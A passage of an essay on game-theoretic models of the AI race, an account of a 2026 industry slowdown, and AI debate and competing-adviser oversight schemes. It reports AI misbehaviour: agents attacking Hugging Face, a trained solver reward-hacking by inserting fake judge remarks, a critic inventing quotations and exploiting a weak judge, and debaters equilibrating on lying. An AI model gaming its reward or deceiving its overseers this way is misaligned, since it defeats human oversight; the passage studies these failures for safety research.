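Root, however, finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. One possible reason is that a decisive weapon ends the game, so a country that expects to win outright need not fear later punishment, and one that expects to lose has no later rounds to protect.

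His next addition is the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this danger with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If I is 10 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 120 when π is 50% and 1,000 when π is 10%. If both countries can reliably retaliate, both can afford to wait.

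The paper argues that waiting offers no such safety in an AGI race. A rival that built an aligned AGI would dominate the country that waited, and one that built a misaligned AGI would ruin both countries.

A simplified calculation shows why a larger catastrophe might not deter a country from racing. Suppose winning is worth 100, racing subtracts 10, and there is a 30% chance of a disaster that subtracts D from both countries' payoffs, whoever builds AGI first. A country that races and wins expects 70 − 10 − 0.3D. If it waits while the other builds AGI, it expects −0.3D. Racing is better by 60 however large D is. But if the other country would wait too, waiting brings 0, and racing is worse once D exceeds 200. The failure of deterrence therefore depends on a country believing that its rival will go ahead regardless.

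In the last step, Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. These could make cooperation possible, and whether they also make it safe depends on how they accumulate. In the first table, suppose each act of sabotage speeds up a reckless race and lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. A lone saboteur then gets 3 instead of 5, its victim gets −2, and mutual sabotage brings −3 each, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

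But suppose one saboteur is enough to cause the full loss of 2, and a second adds nothing. Mutual sabotage then gives each country −1, which is better than the −2 it would get by cooperating with a saboteur. This is an assurance game, and distrust can still lead to mutual sabotage, because a country that thinks it is doomed anyway if its rival races has little reason to hold back alone.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. The paper argues that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating, because under them a race risks a war between great powers as well as a loss of control. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise contrasts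 the AI race with a nuclear arms race, which it accepts is a prisoner's dilemma.

Other writers change the options available to the two countries. In Root's account, sabotage traps them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a regime in which the threat of sabotage keeps both from building dangerous systems. The regime is stable only if each country can see what the other is doing and stop it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparing to avoid disaster whatever the pace of AI development. A country that did this would lose less if its rival moved first, so it would need less trust to cooperate.

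### How the slowdown unfolded

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination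 might be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing that coordination before the government got involved.

In August, OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that month, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

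On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies should give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
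- Democratic governments should seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and pledged to match that commitment, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointing to Meta's decision to delay a model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

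Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

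On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he now asked for legislation, including mandatory audits and speed limits on AI that builds its own successor. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also barred each new model from research on its successors' capabilities for 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wanted the law to require that wait to be 60 to 90 days.

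OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise these limits as they proved their safeguards. By early December the United States had no new law and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan.

### Analysis: what a race game explains

Root's paper appeared on 1 June and the other models are older, so applying them to the events since July is an interpretation not found in the papers.

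The model best fits the companies' conditional promises. With μ = 1, two bitter rivals who don't know their capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.25. If one raises its safety level to 0.8 and the other stays at 0.5, the safer one's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 25% and its payoff falls to about 0.20. If a law holds both to 0.8, each still wins half the time, each one's payoff rises to 0.40, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. A company in this position would hesitate to slow down alone but would welcome a rule that bound everyone.

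Amodei's September plan has this structure. Admitting evaluators probably slows a company only a little, so Anthropic could do it alone. Limits on the pace of progress would slow it more, and he made them conditional on what others do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he now wants binding rules because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

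The fear of being overtaken fits too. If every team's capability is public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). (Freedom Bunker is a partisan site hostile to his proposals, but here it is reporting his essay.)

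Even so, Anthropic delayed its model before any rule required it to. The model of Armstrong and colleagues can explain this because it lets teams choose partial safety, whereas in a two-option prisoner's dilemma cooperating alone is never worthwhile. But the delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. UA.News' Chinese-language overview, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that smaller-scale internal research continued, which makes up some of the lost time. It also reports Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's argument that slower progress suits the companies financially, because each new model costs more than the last. If he is right, financial self-interest explains some of their restraint without any game-theoretic model.

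David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, suggested another motive for Amodei's plan, which he called "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers this. But he would let a regulator decide which companies those are, and a start-up that hoped to become one would have to bear the costs. A company might ask Congress for the same law whether it wanted to escape a race or keep out competitors.

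One way to judge the promises is by what a developer gives up or stands to lose by making them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how a country could credibly show restraint with powerful AI, distinguishes several kinds of costly signal. A sunk cost is a loss the sender takes immediately. Tying one's hands means arranging to take a loss later if one breaks one's word. Anthropic's delay resembles a sunk cost, and admitting evaluators who can report violations comes closer to tying its hands. Endorsing a slower pace requires almost no sacrifice. Google's Demis Hassabis backed the idea in September, but Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

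### Who is missing from a two-player table

Employees are the most obvious omission. The July signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so the two companies were not simply rivals with one aim each. Ya Libnan reports that by late November many staff at both companies believed it was no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Executives depend on such people, who can refuse to work or leave for a rival.

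Amodei thinks this helps safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits people who value it, and asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. An effect of this kind doubled the level of safety in the altered version of the race model.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic also induces others to race towards superintelligence. In the original race model, with bitter rivals who don't know their capabilities, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%. Whether a careful entrant helps therefore depends on how much its example changes the others. Amodei's evidence for that influence is his experience of recruiting.

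A two-player table also leaves out antitrust authorities, who might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down together as an illegal cartel. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, outsiders can make cooperation possible by enforcing the players' promises, but here they might punish developers for making them. According to UA.News, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

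The basic table also can't represent the effect of a public incident, because its payoffs are fixed. Yet the attack on Hugging Face helped change Amodei's mind about the pace of progress. In the illustrative version of Abraham and colleagues' game, raising the perceived cost of hurried AGI from 2 to 4 turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even if the technology hasn't changed.

Finally, these players are trying to change the rules by proposing evaluators, a speed limit and a ceiling on intelligence. Each proposal would change what the other players know or can do. OpenAI plans to publish regular scores for how well its models predict text, as a rough measure of their intelligence. Such scores might help to enforce a ceiling, but in the race model, public information about capability can make close rivals take more risks. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies calculate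 the score differently. Rivals and regulators would therefore both learn less from it.

The incident channel between the United States and China avoids this difficulty, because the two countries can use it to share news of danger without having to reveal how close either is to AGI. It could help two countries in an assurance game see the same risk. But each would have to trust the other's reports, and both would remain free to race.

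Treating countries as single players hides another conflict. Amodei wants companies in democracies to slow down together while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports to China. American companies would be making an agreement with their rivals, but China may see the plan as an attempt to stay ahead at its expense. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and a model with two countries as its only players leaves out his position.

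### Can modellers add what is missing?

A modeller can reply that game theory can represent all of this. Abraham and colleagues cite earlier work that adds rewards and punishments, changes in the cost of computing power, and changes in what the players know. In about 2017, a reader on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page asked Armstrong about adding a government regulator to the race model. The calculation with a legal minimum of 0.8 is a simple way to add one. A modeller can represent employees' preference for careful companies as a lower cost of safety, and an incident as a higher perceived cost of disaster.

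Such additions can change the advice that a model supports. Suppose the legal minimum of 0.8 binds only one of the two bitter rivals, and a foreign team can see this and choose freely. The foreign team can now stay competitive while taking fewer risks, so it does best by raising its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.69. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 27%. The regulated team's payoff also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.31, though the foreign team does better still. A company could therefore benefit from committing to a safety minimum on its own, provided that its rival believes the commitment and responds to it.

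This depends on the rival also fearing a disaster. If the foreign team sees no danger and takes no precautions, the regulated team wins only 2% of the time. Before using the model to recommend a unilateral commitment, an adviser would have to find out what the rival believes about the danger.

The same problem makes prediction hard. Root's conclusion, published before the summer, that shared risks could lead to cooperation fits what followed. But it would also have fit a year of uninterrupted racing, because it claimed only that cooperation could become possible. Abraham and colleagues came closer to a forecast in 2025, when they suggested that incentives would favour acceleration until countries designed ways to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the risks. This has mostly held up, since the United States still has no binding rules and models are still growing more powerful, but they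 did not predict that companies would start to slow down before governments made them.

A modeller can explain Amodei's change of mind after the fact by assuming he came to think a disaster would be worse, and Zuckerberg's dissent by assuming he thinks it would be less bad than Amodei does. Predicting either would have required measuring those beliefs in the spring and stating in advance what level of fear would make each company slow down.

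Anthropic's delay could provide better evidence. Amodei says the company will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. In the race model with public capabilities, a leader falls behind if it gives up more than its lead while its rivals keep going. If Anthropic waits longer than its lead and Google continues to release models, Anthropic must care less about winning, or more about disaster, than a bitter rival would. A restart in January would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might have given in to competition or finished the security work.

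## AI advisers set against each other: debate and competition

Someone who asks AI systems for advice can set the rules they compete under, whereas companies and states in a race mostly have to accept the rules they find. She can decide how many systems to consult, what each one sees and what it has to do to win. Designing such rules is called mechanism design. The aim here is to find rules that lead her to the right answer even though the advisers know more than she does and may not share her aims.

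### Debate and its complexity result

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes setting two AI systems against each other. The debaters take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because the game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to settle the point on which they disagree, not answer the whole question.

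Suppose a charity's accounts have 1,024 entries and an auditor has time to check only one. Debater A says the entries add up to £1 million, and Debater B disagrees. A must give a subtotal for each half of the entries, and the subtotals must add up to A's total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is also wrong. B points to a wrong one, and A must split that half in the same way. After ten rounds a single entry is left, and the auditor compares it with the receipt. If both debaters play optimally, A wins when the total was right and B wins when it was wrong.

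Irving and colleagues state their general result in terms of computational complexity, which sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. A judge working directly can handle questions in NP. For these, someone can support a "yes" with evidence that the judge can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether some route visits 50 towns in under 1,000 miles, because anyone can add up the miles on a proposed route. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the question of whether a player can force a win in certain board games, where a proof might have to cover every possible reply by the opponent. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

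Debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge has only polynomial time. For example, two AIs that disagree about whether White can force a win in chess can play the game out, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also treat such a game as a debate about who wins it. They call the link between AI debate and PSPACE a "promising analogy" and point out that few problems come in the form of a two-player game.

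This argument depends on optimal play. If the AI playing White is merely the better player, it can win from a lost position, and the judge learns the wrong answer. Optimal play can also require an infeasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed doubly-efficient debate, a protocol in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more.

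The result also assumes that the judge checks the last step correctly. An auditor who misreads one receipt in ten at random still decides for the honest debater 90% of the time. But if she always mistakes refunds for income, a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards a refund and win every time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites Voudouris and others as having shown that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win.

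*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem that debate can decide, the number of points in the transcript that the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Oversight therefore requires little human effort, but the verdict depends on very few human judgements, so each one matters more.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Debater B could win the audit only because B could tell which subtotal was wrong. Suppose instead that A claims a bridge is safe and splits the claim into 100 calculations, all of which must be right for the argument to hold. One is wrong, but even an AI would need many years to find it. B has seen the cracks in the bridge and knows the argument must be faulty somewhere. Under the audit's rules, B has to name the faulty calculation but can only guess, so A wins 99 times out of 100. This is called the obfuscated-arguments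 problem. A debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw, even if the opponent knows there is one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds by changing the second debater's task. The prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but the estimator only assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

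In a simplified version of the bridge example, the estimator gives each calculation a 99% chance of being right. It can still consistently say that the bridge is unsafe, because 100 calculations, each with a 1% chance of error, contain one error on average. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it gains nothing on average by betting against these estimates at fair odds. The estimator therefore no longer loses merely because it can't find the error.

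The difficulty now is with true claims. If the bridge is safe, a stubborn estimator can still give each calculation a 99% chance of being right and insist that the bridge is unsafe. The prover knows that every figure should be 100%, but has to convince a judge of a difference of one percentage point. To rule out such cases, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras assume stability, which roughly means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Without this assumption, an honest estimator can still defeat an incorrect argument, but an honest prover may be unable to win with a correct one. That failure is safer than accepting an incorrect argument, but it could make debate of little help with the long chains of reasoning for which people want a superintelligence.

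### What happens with real judges

Irving and colleagues ran a first test of debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four.

Tests with written arguments gave less consistent results. In the earlier work that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. The judge may have gained mostly from quotations from the text, and only a little from the debaters arguing against each other.

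Carro and colleagues' own experiments, from October 2026, did not use hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Participants said which statement in a pair they believed, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one statement, which could be the false one. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

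The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments. The debate percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. This group started well below 50%, so guessing alone would have improved its score, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The evidence that debate moved people in the right direction is stronger than the evidence that it left them well informed. Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges' votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

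AI judges did less well. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers one explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In a comparison version, the first model defended its solution without a critic. For three of the five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. For the other two, it made no difference.

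The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A developer could test both conditions before relying on debate. The pattern is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent criticism captured most of the benefit.

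Competition between advisers may not always be what helps the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of advisers, this format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for two stronger judges. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreement than to choose between two sophisticated arguments.

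### Debate as a way to train models

Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues tested debaters that were already trained models following instructions. The game-theoretic argument is about debaters that have learned to win, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained such debaters at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the answers were right. In the baseline, the solver earned a reward for convincing the judge. The debate version added a critic, using the same model as the solver, that earned whatever share of the reward the solver didn't.

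The baseline solver learned to cheat by inserting remarks made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic in the game, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and accuracy held up. At its best, the debate-trained solver got 74.7% of new problems right, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers. The gain at the peak is small, but maintaining accuracy after the peak matters more, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

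The critic learned to win whether or not its criticisms were right. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded. It invented quotations when facing a deliberately weakened judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that debate training without such limits probably produces a critic that deceives the judge by default. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

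The zero-sum reward produces the scrutiny that the theory predicts, but it also produces any tactic that works on a fallible judge. These results come from mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still influence what else the judge comes to believe from their arguments.

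### Two debaters tell the truth and three lie

Every format so far has two AIs. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, a preprint dated 13 November, Sornwanee (2026) models debates with other numbers of AIs and finds that adding one debater can make a human who was always right always wrong.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the debaters know which is correct but the human doesn't. The debaters commit to answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer and credits one of them at random. If they disagree, they debate for many rounds, and in each round every debater presents a piece of evidence for its own answer. The human then picks the answer that looks more likely and credits a randomly chosen debater who gave it.

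Evidence for the truth is slightly more convincing than evidence for a lie. But the human is prone to selection neglect, meaning she takes evidence at face value without asking why a debater chose to show it. The larger side presents more evidence, so it wins even if it is lying. The truth's small advantage decides the result only when the sides are equal in size.

A debater gets 1 if the human credits it. It also cares slightly about the human, with a weight that is here −0.05, so it loses 0.05 if she ends up with the right answer. Backward induction starts with the last debater. With two debaters, Debater 2 faces these payoffs:

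| Debater 1 has | Debater 2 tells the truth | Debater 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| told the truth | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| lied | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If both tell the truth, Debater 2 has an even chance of getting the credit and loses 0.05, for an expected payoff of 0.45. If Debater 1 has lied, Debater 2 can tell the truth, win the tie and take all the credit, for a payoff of 0.95. Debater 2 therefore tells the truth in either case. Debater 1 foresees this and expects 0.45 from telling the truth and −0.05 from lying. Both therefore tell the truth, although both would prefer the human to be wrong.

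With three debaters, Debater 3 moves last:

| Earlier answers | Debater 3 tells the truth | Debater 3 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Two truths | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| One truth, one lie | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Two lies | 0 | 0.33 |

In the middle row, Debater 3 decides which side wins. It will share the credit with one other debater whichever side it picks, so its slight preference for the human to be wrong leads it to lie.

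Debater 2 does better by lying, whatever Debater 1 has said. If Debater 1 has told the truth and Debater 2 does too, Debater 3 also tells the truth and each gets 0.28. If Debater 2 lies instead, Debater 3 joins it and the two liars get 0.50 each. If Debater 1 has lied, Debater 2 gets 0 by telling the truth, because it ends up alone on the losing side, and 0.33 by lying. Debater 1 knows that the other two will lie whatever it says, so it gets 0 by telling the truth and 0.33 by lying. All three therefore lie, and the human has to accept their unanimous answer.

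Sornwanee proves that the pattern continues with more debaters. Under his conditions, an even number of such debaters all tell the truth and an odd number all lie. The conditions require, among other things, that the weight shrink as the number of debaters grows. The weight of −0.05 meets them for up to four debaters.

### How fragile the result is

If the weight is 0.05 instead of −0.05, the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right. Debater 3 then breaks the tie in favour of the truth (0.55 against 0.50). Debaters 1 and 2 can foresee this, so all three tell the truth. The same reversal happens between −0.001 and 0.001, so whether the human is always right or always wrong depends on a difference in motive far too small for any realistic test to detect.

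Two debaters are much less sensitive to motive. They tell the truth unless the weight falls below −0.5, at which point each cares more than half as much about misleading the human as about winning. But they depend on the truth being easier to argue for. If the lie has the slight advantage instead, it wins ties and both debaters lie. For small weights the four cases are:

| | Debaters slightly prefer the human to be right | Debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong |
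|---|---|---|
| Truth slightly easier to argue for | Two tell the truth, three tell the truth | Two tell the truth, three lie |
| Lie slightly easier to argue for | Two lie, three tell the truth | Two lie, three lie |

Someone choosing between two and three debaters therefore has to decide whether she is more confident about her subject or about her advisers' motives. Irving and colleagues rely on the subject, since their case for debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A result from Carro and colleagues casts some doubt on this. When three copies of one AI model deliberated as judges, a judge who alone was right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern, although with three judges the reversal could be due to chance.

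The prediction that three debaters must lie depends on the order of moves. If the debaters instead commit to their answers simultaneously, telling the truth becomes a dominant strategy when there are two of them. With three, there are two equilibria in which all give the same answer, one where they all tell the truth and one where they all lie, because a debater who switched would be alone on the losing side.

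A designer could also give each answer the same speaking time, however many debaters support it. The true answer then wins whenever at least one debater gives it. Debater 3 would get 0.95 by contradicting two liars and 0.33 by joining them, so all three tell the truth. Equal speaking time removes the problem with three debaters, which arose because the human mistook the amount of evidence for its strength.

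Sornwanee's paper is useful mainly as a counterexample to the idea that adding advisers always makes lying harder. It does not support a general rule that people should consult an even number of AIs. It is a short preprint without experiments, and its theorems about debate cover only questions with two answers. It also assumes that AIs reason as equilibrium players do, which today's language models may not.

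### Biased providers in competition

Debaters want to win, but a company that provides an AI adviser may care more about what its users do, such as which drug they prescribe. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who consults several such providers, none of which shares her aims.

The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant, stays within a margin *m* of the user's own payoff for every action she might take and every possible state of the world. The set of all weighted averages of the payoffs is called their convex hull. Suppose several medical AI models each have a payoff that rewards the best treatment for patients but also favours the drugs of the model's own sponsor. If every drug company sponsors one model, the biases cancel out in the average, and *m* is 0.

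The providers first commit to how their models will answer, as a company does when it releases a model. The user then sees how the models behave and uses them as well as she can. Collina and colleagues prove that if a single, perfectly aligned adviser could have led her to her best action, she does at most 2*m* worse in every Nash equilibrium among the providers than she would with that adviser.

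They give an example with two providers, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who both know whether a defendant is guilty. The judge has these payoffs:

| | Defendant guilty | Defendant innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | 1 |
| Acquit | 1 | 2 |

The prosecutor gets the judge's payoff if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits. The defence lawyer gets the judge's payoff if she acquits and 0 if she convicts. Both lawyers are badly biased, but their payoffs always add up to the judge's.

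Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A judge who always knew the truth would average 2, and one who knew nothing would convict everybody and average 1.67. Suppose each adviser plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" about every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The defendants labelled innocent are equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge, who acquits when the odds are even, lets them all go. She averages 1.67, the same as with no advisers.

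But this isn't an equilibrium once the advisers take account of each other. The prosecutor averages 0.67, since half of the guilty go free, but could get all of them convicted and average 1.33 by revealing the truth about every defendant. The defence lawyer would then average 0.67, so the advisers' payoffs would add up to 2, the judge's maximum. If the judge averages less than 2, the advisers' payoffs must also add up to less than 2, so at least one of them is doing worse than under full honesty and would gain by telling her everything. She therefore averages 2 in every equilibrium.

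The general proof works in the same way. In equilibrium, each provider does at least as well as it would by switching to the answers that a perfectly aligned adviser would give. The weighted average of the providers' payoffs nearly matches the user's payoff, so she does nearly as well as she would with those answers. The same limit on her loss applies if she tries out all the providers and then uses only the best one, as a company might before signing a contract.

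### Testing the assumption

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of biased advisers can come close to a person's aims. In one test, a language model with a simple prompt stood in for the user and rated 1,000 moral scenarios. A hundred rewordings of its prompt stood in for the advisers. The best weighted mix of advisers matched the user's ratings with about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%. On opinion polls, mixes of up to nine language models also matched individual Americans better than the best single model did.

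The test on moral scenarios was easy because the providers were rewordings of the prompt they had to match, though Collina and colleagues got similar results with prompts built around rival ethical theories. More seriously, the experiments measure average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error. A mix can have a low average error because it is close to a person's views on nearly every question, and still be far off on the one that matters most.

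The number of providers may be a problem too. Collina and colleagues show that if each provider tries to match the user's payoffs but makes random errors, enough providers will satisfy the assumption. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, their formula requires about 1,660 independent providers to be 95% sure that the simple average of the providers' payoffs is never more than 0.05 away from the user's. A weighted average might need far fewer, but only a handful of companies build frontier models.

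They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theorem allows and often did better. In most cases, adding a second provider helped her considerably.

### Where competition fails

The theorem considers only what a provider could gain by changing its behaviour alone, so it doesn't cover providers who make deals. In the courtroom example, the defence lawyer loses a third of a point from honesty and the prosecutor gains two-thirds. If a point is worth $300 to the defence lawyer and $100 to the prosecutor, the loss is worth $100 and the gain about $67. The defence lawyer can then pay the prosecutor $80 to keep quiet, which leaves both better off than they would be with honesty and the judge back at 1.67.

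Competition also doesn't correct a bias that all the providers share. Suppose that 60% of patients need a drug. Each medical AI gets a payoff of 1 when a patient receives the right treatment, plus 1.2 for any prescription, whatever the brand. If the AIs reveal nothing, the doctor prescribes to everyone, and each AI averages 1.8 per patient. If any of them told her which patients didn't need the drug, each would average only 1.72, so none has a reason to tell her. She therefore treats 40% of her patients wrongly, and would still do so if more AIs with the same payoffs were added.

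Sornwanee's three liars also share a bias. Exactly one of them gets the credit, so their wishes to win cancel out in the sum of their payoffs, leaving only their common preference for the human to be wrong. Real systems could easily share biases, since their developers train them on similar data and all earn more when people use them more.

Finally, the user has to respond well. In the main version of the model, she understands how each adviser behaves and draws the correct conclusions from what it tells her. Suppose the prosecutor always tells the truth and the defence lawyer always says "innocent". A judge who knows this follows the prosecutor and averages 2. A judge who trusts both equally and tosses a coin when they disagree averages 1.67, the same as if she had heard nothing. Sornwanee's human, who counts evidence without considering its source, makes a similar mistake.

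Collina and colleagues also have a version of their result for an imperfect user, who tends to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best. It holds when her information and the advisers' information overlap in a suitable way, but it is of little practical use as it stands. With two possible actions and a 1% chance of failure, the proof needs a conversation of about 600 trillion rounds to guarantee that she misjudges an action's value by no more than 0.1. Real conversations may reach that accuracy far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

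The user in this model can represent many people only if they all have the same payoffs. A patient who most wants to live longer and one who most wants to avoid side effects may need different advice from the same AI, and a mix of providers that suits one may not suit the other.

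## One AI system and many people who disagree

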